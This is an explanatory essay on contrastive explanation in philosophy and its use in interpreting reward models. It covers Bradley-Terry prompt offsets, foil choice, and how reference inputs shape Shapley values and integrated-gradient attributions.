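Christopher Hitchcock offered a more careful way to do without special contrastive explanations. As Shan reports it, explaining why P rather than Q means explaining P, given that either P or Q is true. In terms of probabilities, a factor $a$ is relevant to the contrast if

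$$P(p \mid a,\ p \text{ or } q) \neq P(p \mid p \text{ or } q).$$

This fits the Bradley-Terry model closely. Suppose a person picks one of several responses, each with a probability proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$. Given that the person picks either A or B, the chance of A is

$$\frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big),$$

which is the Bradley-Terry formula. Among the five toy responses, this person would pick A 69% of the time. Given a choice between A and B4, the figure is 73%, and it would be 50% if A were short. Length therefore helps to explain why A beat B4. Correctness is relevant too, because a wrong A would score 1 and lose to B4 about 95% of the time. Hitchcock's approach therefore admits a cause that Lipton's excludes.

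Shan considers this the most promising way to reduce contrastive explanations to ordinary ones, but doubts that it removes the contrast. A contrastivist could accept the analysis and say that "given P or Q" is just another way to name a foil.

Paul Markwick argued against contrastivism by looking for explanations without foils. Someone who asks why a sample of copper burned green may want to know what produces the green color, without wondering why it wasn't red. Contrastivists usually reply that the person wants to know why it burned green rather than not green. In Shan's reconstruction, Michael Strevens objects that explaining why P rather than not-P requires explaining why not-P failed to occur, which explaining P does not, so the two cannot be the same. Shan agrees that the reply looks like a way to save the theory. An engineer's trace of a reward model resembles Markwick's case, because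 it shows what produced the score without comparing that score with any particular alternative.

Gijsbers, who had defended contrastivism in 2011, proposed a compromise in 2018. According to Shan's summary, Gijsbers argued that a contrastive explanation is a partial explanation of a fact, and that a full, non-contrastive explanation would cover every possible contrast. On this view, contrastivists and their opponents disagree only about words. Shan objects that if a full explanation must cover every contrast, nobody ever has one. Shan adds that if real explanations contain contrasts among causes as well as effects, sorting them into contrastive and non-contrastive may not be useful. Shan suggests that philosophers may need a theory of why explanations are relative that does not rely on contrasts.

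The compromise depends on which contrasts we include. If we explained a reward model's margin for response A over every other possible response to the prompt, we would still not have explained why A scored 5 and not 105, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the margins unchanged. A full explanation would also have to contrast A's score with other scores that A itself might have received.

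### Two types of question in Miller's account

Miller's account distinguishes these contrasts using structural causal models, which represent a system as variables and equations that determine their values. $M$ denotes the causal model, $u$ denotes the outside conditions, and $(M, u) \models \varphi$ means that the fact $\varphi$ is true in $M$ under $u$. For a reward model, $M$ can be the network and $u$ the prompt and response it receives.

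An alternative question is about one situation and something that might have happened in it:

$$\text{Why } (M, u) \models \varphi \text{ rather than } \psi\,?$$

A congruent question is about two situations that both occurred:

$$\text{Why } (M, u) \models \varphi \text{ but } (M', u') \models \psi\,?$$

Miller takes the distinction from Petri Ylikoski, who calls the second actual event a surrogate because it stands in for a claim about what might have happened in the first case.

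For both types, the answer is a pair of settings of the same variables, $X = x$ and $X = y$, and $X = x$ must be part of a cause of the fact. In an alternative question, $X = y$ must be part of a cause of the foil in some altered version of the situation. In a congruent question, $X = y$ must be part of a cause of what actually happened in the other case. Every variable must have a different value in the two settings, which is Miller's version of the Difference Condition, and the set of variables must be as large as these rules allow.

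Miller's example is a program that classifies pictures of insects and spiders. In its simplified data, a bee and a fly each have six legs, five eyes and compound eyes. They differ in that a bee has a stinger and four wings, while a fly has no stinger and two wings. The answer to "Why did the program classify this as a bee rather than a fly?" consists of two pairs, "stinger, no stinger" and "four wings, two wings". The answer is the same if we ask why the program classified one picture as a bee and another as a fly.

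The two answers agree because the program's data contain only one description of a fly. The answers can differ with a reward model because many texts receive the same score.

The two situations in a congruent question can also involve different models, so a developer could ask why A scored 5 before an update and 3 after it. This is risky for Bradley-Terry models because the update may have changed only the offset, which doesn't affect the model's preferences. It would be safer to ask why A's margin over a particular response changed.

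Gijsbers analyzes compatible contrasts differently. He argues that the question about Smith and Jones is really two questions, why Smith got paresis and why Jones did not, and that we answer them by applying the same generalization twice. A scalar reward model also applies the same function twice, once to each response. But reward models are still a problem for his analysis, because the data can explain why A scored 3 points more than B2 without explaining why A scored 5 or why B2 scored 2. Both scores contain the same arbitrary offset, which cancels in the difference.

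### Three questions about one comparison

Response B2 is correct but short and unsourced, and it scored 2. Three questions about A and B2 sound much alike.

"Why did A score above B2?" is a congruent question, because the reward model scored both responses. A scored higher because it is sourced and long, while B2 is neither, and these two attributes account for the whole 3-point margin. Both scores come from the same network and prompt, so the offset cancels.

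"Why did A score 5 rather than 2?" is an alternative question about A's own score and would make sense even if B2 did not exist. If we consider only changes to the response, the answer is again sources and length, because A would have scored 2 only if it had been correct, short and unsourced. But A would also have scored 2 if a developer had subtracted 3 from every score on the prompt. To rule out this explanation, the person asking has to hold the offset fixed.

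A numerical foil can also leave the alternative text ambiguous. A would have scored 1 if it had been long and wrong, with or without sources. Naming B1 as the foil would specify whether the alternative keeps the sources.

Another question about the pair is why the preference was not reversed. The foil is then the outcome in which B2 scores higher than A. We could leave B2 unchanged and edit A.

| Version of A | Score | Margin over B2 |
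|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 3 |
| Short | 4 | 2 |
| Unsourced | 3 | 1 |
| Short and unsourced | 2 | 0 |
| Wrong, but sourced and long | 1 | −1 |

Removing both of A's advantages over B2 produces only a tie. To reverse the preference, we have to make A wrong. A's correctness, which B2 shares, therefore explains why the preference was not reversed.

So the sources and length explain the margin, while correctness explains why the preference did not reverse. An auditor who confuses these two questions might see that an introduced error reverses the preference and conclude that A beat B2 by being correct, although B2 is correct too. Or the auditor might explain the margin properly but wrongly expect the preference to reverse once A loses its sources and extra length.

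The answer to the third question also depends on which edits we allow. If we could change both responses, we could add sources to B2, raising its score to 4, and remove them from A, lowering its score to 3. The preference would then reverse without any errors.

### How people guess the foil

People rarely spell out which of these questions they mean. *Why Someone Asked ‘Why’* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) reports an experiment on how listeners work out an unstated foil. The two Stanford psychologists showed each of 200 people in the United States 15 short stories, three versions of each of five scenarios. In one scenario, Sally opens a window, and the versions differ in who wants cooler air and whether the window or the air conditioning would work better.

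One group of 51 people read the question "Why did Sally open the window?" and chose whether the questioner wanted to know why Sally and not Frank opened it, why she opened it instead of leaving it closed, or why she didn't turn on the air conditioning. Three other groups of about 50 judged the corresponding events without seeing the question. The first of these said what could happen next, before learning what Sally did. The other two were told that she had opened the window. One then chose the event closest to what happened, and the other chose what could have happened instead.

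Besch and Gerstenberg then compared the percentage of people who chose each option. The choice of foil correlated most strongly with judgments of what could have happened instead (0.82), and less strongly with judgments of closeness (0.62) and of what people expected beforehand (0.58). The first measure alone accounted for 67% of the variation in foil choices, and adding the other two raised this only to 72%.

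Listeners thus seem to reconsider the possibilities once they know the outcome. But expectations before and after the event correlated at 0.86, so the experiment cannot cleanly separate the two. It also covered only everyday actions, with three ready-made foils for each, and Besch and Gerstenberg told participants to assume that the questioner shared their knowledge.

That assumption often fails for reward models. A user who sees that A won may have expected a shorter answer to win. The engineer who replies may know that the model has often rewarded long answers, and assume the user is asking why A beat a wrong answer of the same length. Both foils are sensible, but the engineer's explanation could be correct and still not answer the user's question.

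Besch and Gerstenberg also gave the task to four language models, sampling 50 answers per question. Llama 3.1 70B's most common choice of foil matched people's in 12 of the 15 stories, and GPT-5.2's matched in 10. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, matched in 6 and 5, where random guessing would give about 5. All four models are now old, and newer ones may do better. Besch and Gerstenberg recommend that people state the foil when asking chatbots why-questions. The advice also applies to anyone who asks a language model to explain a reward model's scores. RewardExplainer receives both responses, which avoids part of the problem, but the responses don't show whether the user wants to know about the margin or about what would reverse the preference.

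### Which claims need contrastivism

Few claims about reward models depend on strong contrastivism, the thesis that all explanation is contrastive. The claim that comparisons do not determine the prompt offset follows from algebra, and Markwick could accept it without changing his view about copper. The claim that length explains A's lead over B4 but not its lead over B1 requires only that some questions have foils and that the answers can vary with them. Lipton's examples support this, and Hitchcock's analysis is compatible with it.

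An auditor also doesn't need the strong thesis to justify naming the foil. Shan describes a weaker thesis from Ylikoski, that we can analyze everything we explain as a contrast and that doing so is fruitful. The experiment also gives a practical reason, because listeners who have to guess a foil don't all guess the same one. Miller's survey of more than 250 papers on explanation found that people usually ask contrastive questions. This is good evidence about what users of an explanation want, but it doesn't show that non-contrastive explanations are impossible.

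The strong thesis is needed to claim that the engineer's trace of A's score explains nothing without a foil, or that a predicted correctness grade of 4 can be explained only by contrast with other grades. Markwick's and Strevens's arguments cast doubt on both claims. Even if contrastivism is true, an explanation of a reward model's score need not mention a second response, because the foil for A's score of 5 could be a score of 2 for the same response.

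## How the comparison input changes Shapley and gradient attributions

We can use Lipton's Difference Condition to list how response A differs from the short wrong answer B3, but we need another rule to divide A's 5-point lead among correctness, source and length. Shapley values and integrated gradients are two widely used rules for this. Both compare the input with another input, which could be the foil, but in practice many people use an average of many examples or an input of all zeros.

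### Shapley values with the foil as the reference

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its players. Suppose that a group $S$ could earn $v(S)$ without the others, and that an empty group earns nothing. Let the players join one at a time, credit each with the increase in earnings on joining, and average these credits over every possible order. For $n$ players, player $i$ receives

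$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $N$ is the set of all players and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ join before $i$.

To explain a model's score, we treat the input's features as the players. We then have to decide what the score would be if some features were absent, since a reward model can't score a response that is neither correct nor incorrect. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, take the missing values from one reference input and call the result a single-reference game. Write $a$ for A's features, $b$ for the foil's features and $f$ for the score on a fixed prompt. Let $z_S$ be a composite with A's values for the features in $S$ and the foil's values for the rest. Then

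$$v(S) = f(z_S) - f(b).$$

The composite is the foil when $S$ is empty and A when $S$ contains every feature, so the Shapley values add up to the margin, $f(a) - f(b)$.

With B3 as the foil, the three attributes can be added in six orders. In three of them, correctness comes before the source, and correctness and the source add 2 points each. In the other three, the source comes first and adds nothing because the answer is still wrong, and correctness then adds 4. Length always adds 1. Averaged over the six orders, correctness adds 3 points, the source 1 and length 1. Other foils give very different averages.

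| Foil | Foil's score | A's margin | Correctness | Source | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 (wrong, sourced, long) | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 (correct, unsourced, short) | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B3 (wrong, unsourced, short) | 0 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| B4 (correct, sourced, short) | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Equal average | 1.75 | 3.25 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

An attribute that A shares with the foil always gets an attribution of 0, because replacing A's value with the foil's changes nothing. The Difference Condition also excludes these attributes. Correctness gets 4 points against B1 and 0 against B4, although A and the reward model are the same in both rows.

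### What an average over foils explains

The last row of the table doesn't answer any of the four questions. Someone asking why A beat B4 would conclude from it that correctness mattered most, although B4 is also correct. Someone asking about B1 would see 1.5 points credited to the source and length, which B1 shares with A.

Many attribution methods report averages over references. Merrick and Taly prove that if we replace absent features with values drawn from a population of references, the resulting Shapley values equal the average of the values from the single-reference games. This holds because Shapley values are linear in $v$, so averaging the games averages the attributions.

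The average does answer a fifth question, namely why A scored 3.25 points above the mean of the other four responses. A developer using GRPO might well ask a similar question, since GRPO subtracts the group's mean score, which includes A's. If A counts as one of its own foils, with attributions of zero, the averages become 1.4, 0.6 and 0.6. They add up to 2.6, which is how far A scored above the group mean of 2.4.

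But the answer depends on which responses are in the group. If the group had one response like B1 and nine like B4, correctness would get 0.4 points and length 0.9, so length would now appear to matter more.

An average can also hide large effects that cancel out. Merrick and Taly trained a model to predict hourly bicycle rentals and explained a prediction of 210. Averaged over references from the dataset, the attribution to the hour of day was only 3 rentals, compared with 47 for temperature. But the hour had the largest attribution in absolute value in more than 60% of the individual comparisons. It raised the prediction relative to some references and lowered it relative to others.

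In Merrick and Taly's loan example, the model gave a rejected applicant a default risk of 0.28. Compared with all applicants, the applicant's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each received an attribution of 0.00. Compared with accepted applicants only, they received 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts was the largest factor in both cases, but the broader comparison made three factors that contributed to the rejection look irrelevant. Merrick and Taly therefore begin their three-step procedure by choosing a contrastive question.

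### A foil that is only subtracted has no effect

It might seem that we could explain a margin more simply, by applying an attribution method to the difference between the two scores. Suppose a developer computes $f(a) - k$, where $k$ is the foil's score, but represents absent features in some other way, such as with blank tokens. Each term of the Shapley formula then contains

$$\big[f(z_{S \cup \{i\}}) - k\big] - \big[f(z_S) - k\big] = f(z_{S \cup \{i\}}) - f(z_S),$$

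so $k$ disappears. Gradients behave the same way. The gradient measures how fast the score would change if we changed one feature slightly, and the foil's score does not depend on A's features, so

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial a_i}\big[f(a) - f(b)\big] = \frac{\partial f(a)}{\partial a_i}.$$

The result holds for any method with two common properties, linearity and the dummy property. Linearity means that the attributions for a difference between two functions are the difference between their attributions. The dummy property means that a feature gets zero attribution if the function doesn't depend on it. A constant depends on no feature, so all its attributions are zero, and subtracting it from a function leaves the function's attributions unchanged.

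If we treat the toy model's attributes as continuous, the gradient at A is 4 for correctness, 2 for the source and 1 for length. These values sum to 7, which matches none of the margins. They are also the same for all four foils, so a heat map of A's tokens drawn from the gradient of "A minus B1" would be identical to one drawn from the gradient of "A minus B4".

Explaining the preference probability $\sigma(f(a) - k)$ instead of the margin makes only a small difference. The probability's gradient is the margin's gradient multiplied by $\sigma(m)(1 - \sigma(m))$, where $m$ is the margin. This factor is about 0.197 for B4 and 0.0066 for B3, so every gradient attribution is about 30 times larger against B4 than against B3, but the ratio stays at 4 to 2 to 1. The ratios between Shapley values can change, because the logistic function is nonlinear. But only the foil's score enters the calculation,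 so two foils with the same score would produce the same explanation, however different their texts were.

The foil's content matters only if it affects what the method varies. In a single-reference game, the foil supplies the replacement values. The method could also vary the features of both responses together. Pref-SHAP, a version of Shapley values for paired comparisons, does this. Or the method could vary something that both scores depend on, such as the prompt. The gradient of $r(x, A) - r(x, B)$ with respect to the words of the prompt $x$ contains a nonzero term for each response.

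*GrAInS* (2025), a method for steering language models, uses this last arrangement. It attributes the difference between the log-probabilities of a preferred and a dispreferred output to the tokens of their shared prompt. Removing the tokens with large positive attributions weakened the model's preference, and removing those with large negative ones strengthened it. For a reward model, this approach would also cancel prompt offsets. These offsets depend on the prompt, so they would affect the attributions if we attributed A's score alone to the prompt.

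The constant-foil result also shows that a prompt offset can't affect attributions to the response's features, as long as we subtract the reference's score. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) uses Shapley values to turn a reward model's single score into a reward for each token of a response. It scores subsets of the tokens in their original order, so the reference is an empty response. The attributions add up to the full reward only if the empty response scores zero. If a developer set its value to zero instead of using its actual score, the Shapley formula would divide any prompt offset equally among the tokens, regardless of their content. With an offset of 100, each token in a 10-token response would get 10 extra points.

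### Why the uniqueness theorem doesn't settle the choice

Merrick and Taly apply four Shapley methods to the same prediction and get different attributions, even though the Shapley value is the only rule with all four properties that its advocates often cite. Its attributions add up to the total, interchangeable players receive the same amount, players who never contribute receive nothing, and the attributions are linear in $v$.

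In one example, a moving company uses a model to decide whom to hire. Half of the applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who don't, and 10% are women who don't. One version of the model hires every man, and the other hires only men who lift well. The applicant in question is a man who lifts well, so both versions give him a score of 1.

| Method | Source of the missing values | "Hire men": male | "Hire men": lifting | "Hire men who lift": male | "Hire men who lift": lifting |
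|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | applicants who match on the features present | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.028 | 0.472 |
| KernelSHAP | all applicants | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| QII | each feature drawn separately | 0.10 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.475 |
| IME | every combination equally likely | 0.50 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The single-reference games explain most of the disagreement. The model hires men who lift well. When such a man is compared with a man who can't lift, lifting receives the whole point. When he is compared with a woman who can't lift, lifting and being male receive half a point each. Neither receives anything when he is compared with an applicant just like him. KernelSHAP weights these results by 40%, 10% and 50%, which gives 0.45 for lifting and 0.05 for being male. IME gives each of the four possible combinations a weight of 25%, even though no applicants are women who lift well, and the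 two features come out equal.

SHAP, as its developers originally defined it, assigns credit based on the score we would expect if we knew only some of the applicant's features. Since every good lifter in this population is a man, learning that the applicant lifts well tells us that the first model will hire him. Lifting therefore gets half the credit even though the model never uses it, which makes it harder to see that the model relies only on sex.

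Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, explain why the theorem allows this. The theorem applies to a function $v$ that assigns a value to each group of players. A machine-learning model takes complete inputs, so somebody must first convert it into such a function, and the theorem doesn't specify a method. Each conversion gives its own "unique" Shapley values. The four properties hold for $v$, but not necessarily for the model.

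In one example, a model outputs $y^2$ and never uses $x$. Almost all inputs have $x = 1$ and $y$ equal to 1 or 2, so the average output is about 2.5. The input to be explained is a rare case with $x = y = 5$ and an output of 25. Either value is enough to identify this case, so the conditional method splits the difference from the average equally, giving $x$ and $y$ 11.25 each. In the extreme case where every feature value of an input is unique in the dataset, all the features receive equal credit whatever the model does. The conditional method also gave credit to seven of the ten variables in a linear model of diabetes progression, though those seven had no effect on the model's output.

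*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes the view that this is not a mistake, because an auditor may want to detect a proxy, a feature that carries information about another one. For a reward model, this approach might credit the number of citations with points that came from length, because long answers tend to have more citations. That could help someone studying which kinds of responses score well, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know whether adding a citation would raise the score.

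Sundararajan and Najmi prefer the single-reference game, which they call Baseline Shapley, and they prove a uniqueness result for it. Their method takes the reference as an input, so the result determines how to divide A's margin over B1 once we have chosen B1, but not whether we should have chosen B4 instead.

### Integrated gradients and the search for a neutral baseline

Shapley values require a model to score many composites, and their number doubles with each added feature. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, a method for neural networks that requires less computation.

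Ordinary gradients can miss an input's effect on the output. For example, a function might rise from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stay flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a gradient-based explanation would give $x$ no credit, even though increasing $x$ from 0 raised the output. A reward model might behave this way with length if extra words raised the score up to a point and then stopped mattering.

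Integrated gradients avoid the problem by moving in a straight line from a baseline $b$ to the input $a$ and adding up the gradients along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i = (a_i - b_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_i}\big(b + \alpha(a - b)\big)\, d\alpha.$$

The chain rule gives the score's rate of change with respect to $\alpha$ as the sum over features of $(a_i - b_i)$ times the partial derivative of $f$ with respect to feature $i$. Integrating that rate from $\alpha = 0$ to $\alpha = 1$ gives the total change, so the attributions add up to $f(a) - f(b)$, a property called completeness. In practice, implementations approximate the integral with 20 to 300 steps.

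In the toy model, if the formula also applies to fractional values, integrated gradients reproduce all four single-foil rows of the table. But integrated gradients and Shapley values can differ. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 3)$, integrated gradients give all the credit to $x_1$, which is the smaller number at every point on the path, while Shapley values give each number half. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective. They argued that integrated gradients was the only method of its type to treat interchangeable features equally. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that others later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and gives four other sets of conditions that only integrated gradients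 satisfies.

Integrated gradients, like Baseline Shapley, require a choice of baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues advised developers to choose one with a score near zero and no meaningful content, so that people could interpret the attributions in terms of the input alone. They suggested a black image for pictures. For text, they replaced each word's embedding, the list of numbers a network uses to represent the word, with a vector of zeros. They acknowledged that this is not a valid input, but argued that it works because unimportant words tend to have embeddings close to zero.

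This advice doesn't work for a Bradley-Terry reward model, because a prompt offset can give any response a score of zero, so a score near zero doesn't show that a baseline is neutral. The advice makes more sense for a model that predicts ratings, where a helpfulness grade of 0 means "not helpful", but even then the baseline is a bad response rather than an absence of content.

In images, a black pixel gets no credit against a black baseline because the formula multiplies by $a_i - b_i$, even if the network recognizes an object by its dark parts. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) suggests that the need for a baseline that suits every input may be a fundamental flaw, because such a baseline may not exist.

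Researchers have tried many replacements, including average images, blurred copies of the input, and expected gradients, which average the attributions over baselines drawn from the training data (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*). *FRInGe* (2026) includes an example from particle physics, where averaging over background events gave more meaningful results than a baseline of zeros. Averaging makes the result less dependent on any one baseline, but it raises the same problem as the average over the four toy foils.

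The choice of baseline still makes a large difference. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compares three baselines on 500 images, using a score that is higher when the pixels an attribution ranks highly affect the classifier. Ordinary integrated gradients scored 0.156 with a black image, 0.272 with an average color and 0.304 with a blurred copy. Scores for the paper's own method, which takes a different path from the baseline to the input, varied much less, from 0.314 to 0.345.

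We can't simply use such tests to find the best baseline, because many of them use a baseline too. In a deletion test, the experimenter replaces the highest-ranked pixels and measures how far the output falls. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that, for a linear model, integrated gradients are among the best methods when the replacement pixels are zeros, but plain gradients and a smoothed version of them are the best when the replacements are random noise.

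### Is dependence on the baseline a defect?

Critics treat this sensitivity as a fault in the methods. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) describes the choice of a single baseline as somewhat arbitrary but highly influential. It gives the example of a linear model that uses height, weight and gender, with a baseline of zeros. If the developer codes men as 0, being male receives an attribution of 0. If the developer codes men as 1 and adjusts the model to give the same predictions, being male receives −10 for the same person.

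The toy model has the same problem. Suppose we replace the attribute "long" with "short", so that A's value is 0 instead of 1. A baseline of zeros then stands for a long, wrong, unsourced answer instead of a short one, so length gets no credit where it previously got 1 point.

In *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, Lu (2025) raises a different problem, that replacement words can distort Shapley values through their own effects on the prediction. A classifier correctly labeled the film review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. Based on tests of rankings that researchers had proposed, Lu considers "plot" the second most important word for this verdict, but Shapley values often ranked it wrongly because of the replacement words. For example, the classifier gave "script is fun but vague" a 0.82 probability of being negative and "plot is fun but vague" a 0.71 probability, so restoring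 "plot" seemed to make the review less negative. Lu recommends favoring replacements that carry no information about the label.

Defenders reply that changing the baseline changes the question. Sarpong and Commey use the function $x_1 x_2$ at the point $(1, 1)$. With a baseline of $(0, 0)$, each variable receives half the credit. With a baseline of $(1, 0)$, $x_2$ receives all the credit, because $x_1$ is the same in both inputs. Both answers are correct for their respective questions. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) goes further and counts an explicit baseline as a possible advantage, because it makes the question clear.

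Work outside language models shows that people can choose the comparison input well. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) explains a predicted house price by comparing the house with a similar one, much as an appraiser would. In one case, having less floor area than the comparable house lowered the price by $27,000, and having less traffic noise raised it by $38,000. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) compares a medical image with a disease-free version of the same image. If that version is perfect, only the diseased parts receive credit, and slight errors in it change the attributions only slightly. Explanations can therefore depend on the baseline without being erratic, because similar foils can lead to similar answers.

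The reply is convincing when the baseline is something a person might ask about. B1 and B4 are both sensible foils for A, so the explanation should change between them. The reply is much weaker for a baseline of zeros. Nobody asks why A scored higher than a sequence of blank embeddings, and a developer who switches from "long" to "short" doesn't mean to ask a new question. Likewise, nobody asked Lu's classifier to compare "plot" with "script".

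For reward models, the offset proof strengthens the defenders' case, because we can't use preference data to tell which score marks a neutral response. An explanation that doesn't state its baseline still uses one, but the reader can't tell what it is.

### Doubts about Shapley values as contrastive explanations

Shapley values may not be the kind of answer people want, even with a stated foil. Kumar and colleagues accept that Shapley values can be read as answers to contrastive questions, but find several problems with that reading.

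The usual question is why the model produced $f(x)$ rather than its average output. But there may be no input that produces the average, in which case nobody who understood the situation would have expected it. In the toy model, the average score of the four foils is 1.75, but no response can score 1.75 because wrong answers score 0 or 1 and correct ones score at least 2. Using a particular reference input avoids this objection, but someone has to choose it.

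Kumar and colleagues' deeper objection is to averaging over orders. Each step in an order contrasts a composite that has a feature with the same composite without it. They doubt that averaging all these contrasts summarizes them sensibly, because people select the contrasts that matter to them. Correctness received 3 points against B3, but no edit to correctness changes any toy response's score by 3. Correcting B3 raises its score by 2 and introducing an error into A lowers A's score by 4, and the attribution averages these two changes.

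This objection applies only where features interact. Against B1, B2 and B4, each attribute adds the same number of points regardless of order, so the Shapley value is also the effect of a real edit. Against B3, one could avoid the problem by reporting both figures, 2 and 4, and explaining that the difference comes from the source.

Many of the composites may also be unlike anything the model saw in training. If one feature in a dataset is always the product of two others, a composite that takes those two features from one input and their product from another is impossible, but the model's score for it still affects the explanation. Kumar and colleagues cite Slack and colleagues, who built discriminatory models that looked fair under KernelSHAP because they behaved differently on such inputs. Pieces of two real texts usually don't combine as freely as the toy attributes do.

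Shapley values can also mislead someone deciding how to change an input. Suppose the score is $2 - (x - 1)^2$ and $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. An input with $x = 1$ gets the highest possible score, 2, and the average score is 0, so $x$ receives an attribution of 2. Any change to $x$ would lower the score, though a reader might take the positive attribution as a reason to raise it. Similarly, if a reward model preferred answers of about 300 words, a 300-word response could receive a large positive attribution for length, and a developer who then asked for longer answers would lower the scores.

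These are misreadings rather than errors in the numbers, but they seem to be common. Kumar and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output but still relied on it to decide whether a model was ready to use.

### Choosing references for a purpose

Watson (2022), in *Rational Shapley Values*, keeps the Shapley formula but changes the reference inputs. Watson argues that explanations should depend on who is asking and why, and writes of the usual ways of filling in missing values that "each is the right answer to a different question". The user specifies a contrasting outcome and any features to hold fixed, and the method draws references only from inputs that meet these conditions, which Watson calls the relevant subspace.

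Watson tested the idea on a model built to imitate COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. He compared 264 defendants with very high predicted risk to 356 who were at most 33 years old, had at least one prior offense and fell in the lower half of predicted risk. Race received some credit when the reference was the whole dataset. The gap between Black and white defendants in the credit given to race was significantly larger when the reference was the narrower group and missing values were drawn without regard to the features present.

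In another example, two diabetes patients, Bert and Ernie, have identical medical data but prefer different diets, and their explanations use different reference groups. Bert's explanation attributes 95 points of predicted disease progression to body mass index and 29 to blood pressure, while Ernie's attributes 43 to body mass index and 67 to blood pressure. Each patient learns about the risk factor that his preferred diet is better at reducing.

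Watson ranks reference groups by how useful the resulting explanation is to the user. For a defendant deciding whether to sue, the narrower COMPAS group ranks higher because it makes bias look more likely. But an auditor who chose foils this way could favor groups that support the conclusion they already wanted.

*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (Albini, Long and colleagues, 2022) uses a more mechanical rule. To explain a rejected loan application, it uses the 100 most similar applications that the model accepted as references. It also reports whether each of the applicant's features is above or below the average for that group, so the applicant knows which way to change it. This addresses one of Kumar and colleagues' complaints.

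They tested this on two credit datasets and one of wine ratings, with simulated users who changed only the most important features until the decision reversed. On all three datasets, their explanations more often reduced the change needed for a reversal than increased it, compared with explanations that used the whole training set or all the examples from the other class. Part of the advantage may have come from the directions rather than the references, because the competing explanations used one set of directions for every applicant. The simulation also assumes that real people would act on the explanations as the simulated users did.

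In the toy model, this rule would help someone who wanted to know why A passed a filter with a cut-off of 3, which B1, B2 and B3 all failed. B1 is the most similar to A because it differs only in correctness, so an explanation with B1 as the only reference would give correctness all 4 points. But B2 is correct and failed because it is short and has no source. Using more neighbors would include B2's reasons for failing, but would average them with B1's.

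## Attributing a comparison between two free texts

The toy responses are easy to compare because each one is either correct or wrong, sourced or unsourced, long or short. To find out how much A's source added to its score, we give A the foil's value for that attribute and score A again. We can't swap words between two freely written answers in the same way, because their words don't correspond one to one. If A has 200 words and the foil has 50, the foil has no counterpart to A's 120th word.

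### Masking each response separately

One way around the problem is to compare each response with a blank version of itself. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* gives an example in which the reply "I like apples" scores 2.1. The reply scores 0 with all three words hidden behind placeholders, 1.2 with only "apples" visible, and 1.7 with "like apples" visible. The Shapley formula uses the scores for all eight combinations of visible and hidden words to assign 0.32 points to "I", 0.62 to "like" and 1.17 to "apples", which add up to 2.1 apart from rounding.

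Suppose the foil is "Pears taste better", which scores 1.5, and its three words receive 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4. The fully masked text, written $\varnothing$, is the same for both replies, so it cancels when we subtract one total from the other:

$$\sum_i \phi_i(A) - \sum_j \phi_j(B) = [r(x,A) - r(x,\varnothing)] - [r(x,B) - r(x,\varnothing)] = r(x,A) - r(x,B).$$

The two lists together account for the whole margin of 0.6, but they don't pair the words, so we can't tell whether to compare "apples" with "pears" or with "better". The first list would also be the same for any other foil.

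The masked texts cancel only if they are identical. If a placeholder replaces each hidden word, a 200-word response becomes 200 placeholders and a 50-word response becomes 50. The reward model may score these differently, and that difference is not attributed to any word in either list. A bias toward long answers could therefore be missing from the explanation. Deleting the words instead gives both responses the same empty baseline, but then any effect of length is spread over the individual words.

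*Preference learning in shades of gray* applies two masking methods, SHAP and LIME, to reward models. LIME scores many randomly masked copies of a text and fits a linear model to the scores, which gives each word a weight. The reward models combine a language model's representation of the text with four measured features: length, toxicity, refusal and similarity to the prompt. Adding these features raised the best model's accuracy on pairs from 0.72 to 0.83.

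The paper runs SHAP and LIME on the chosen and rejected responses separately, and its SHAP formula averages changes in the score of a single response. The results therefore explain each score on its own, and readers have to compare the two lists of attributions themselves to learn about the margin between the scores.

In one pair, a user says that getting drunk makes them feel better. The chosen reply suggests deep breaths or mindfulness, while the rejected one says it's glad the user is enjoying the alcohol. The SHAP value of "alcohol" is 0.72 in the chosen reply and 0.14 in the rejected one. Both replies use the word twice, so its presence can't explain the gap. The paper attributes the gap to context, which is plausible, but no entry in either list measures context. The two methods also give opposite signs to "enjoying" in the rejected reply, with a SHAP value of −0.033 and a LIME weight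 of +0.0075.

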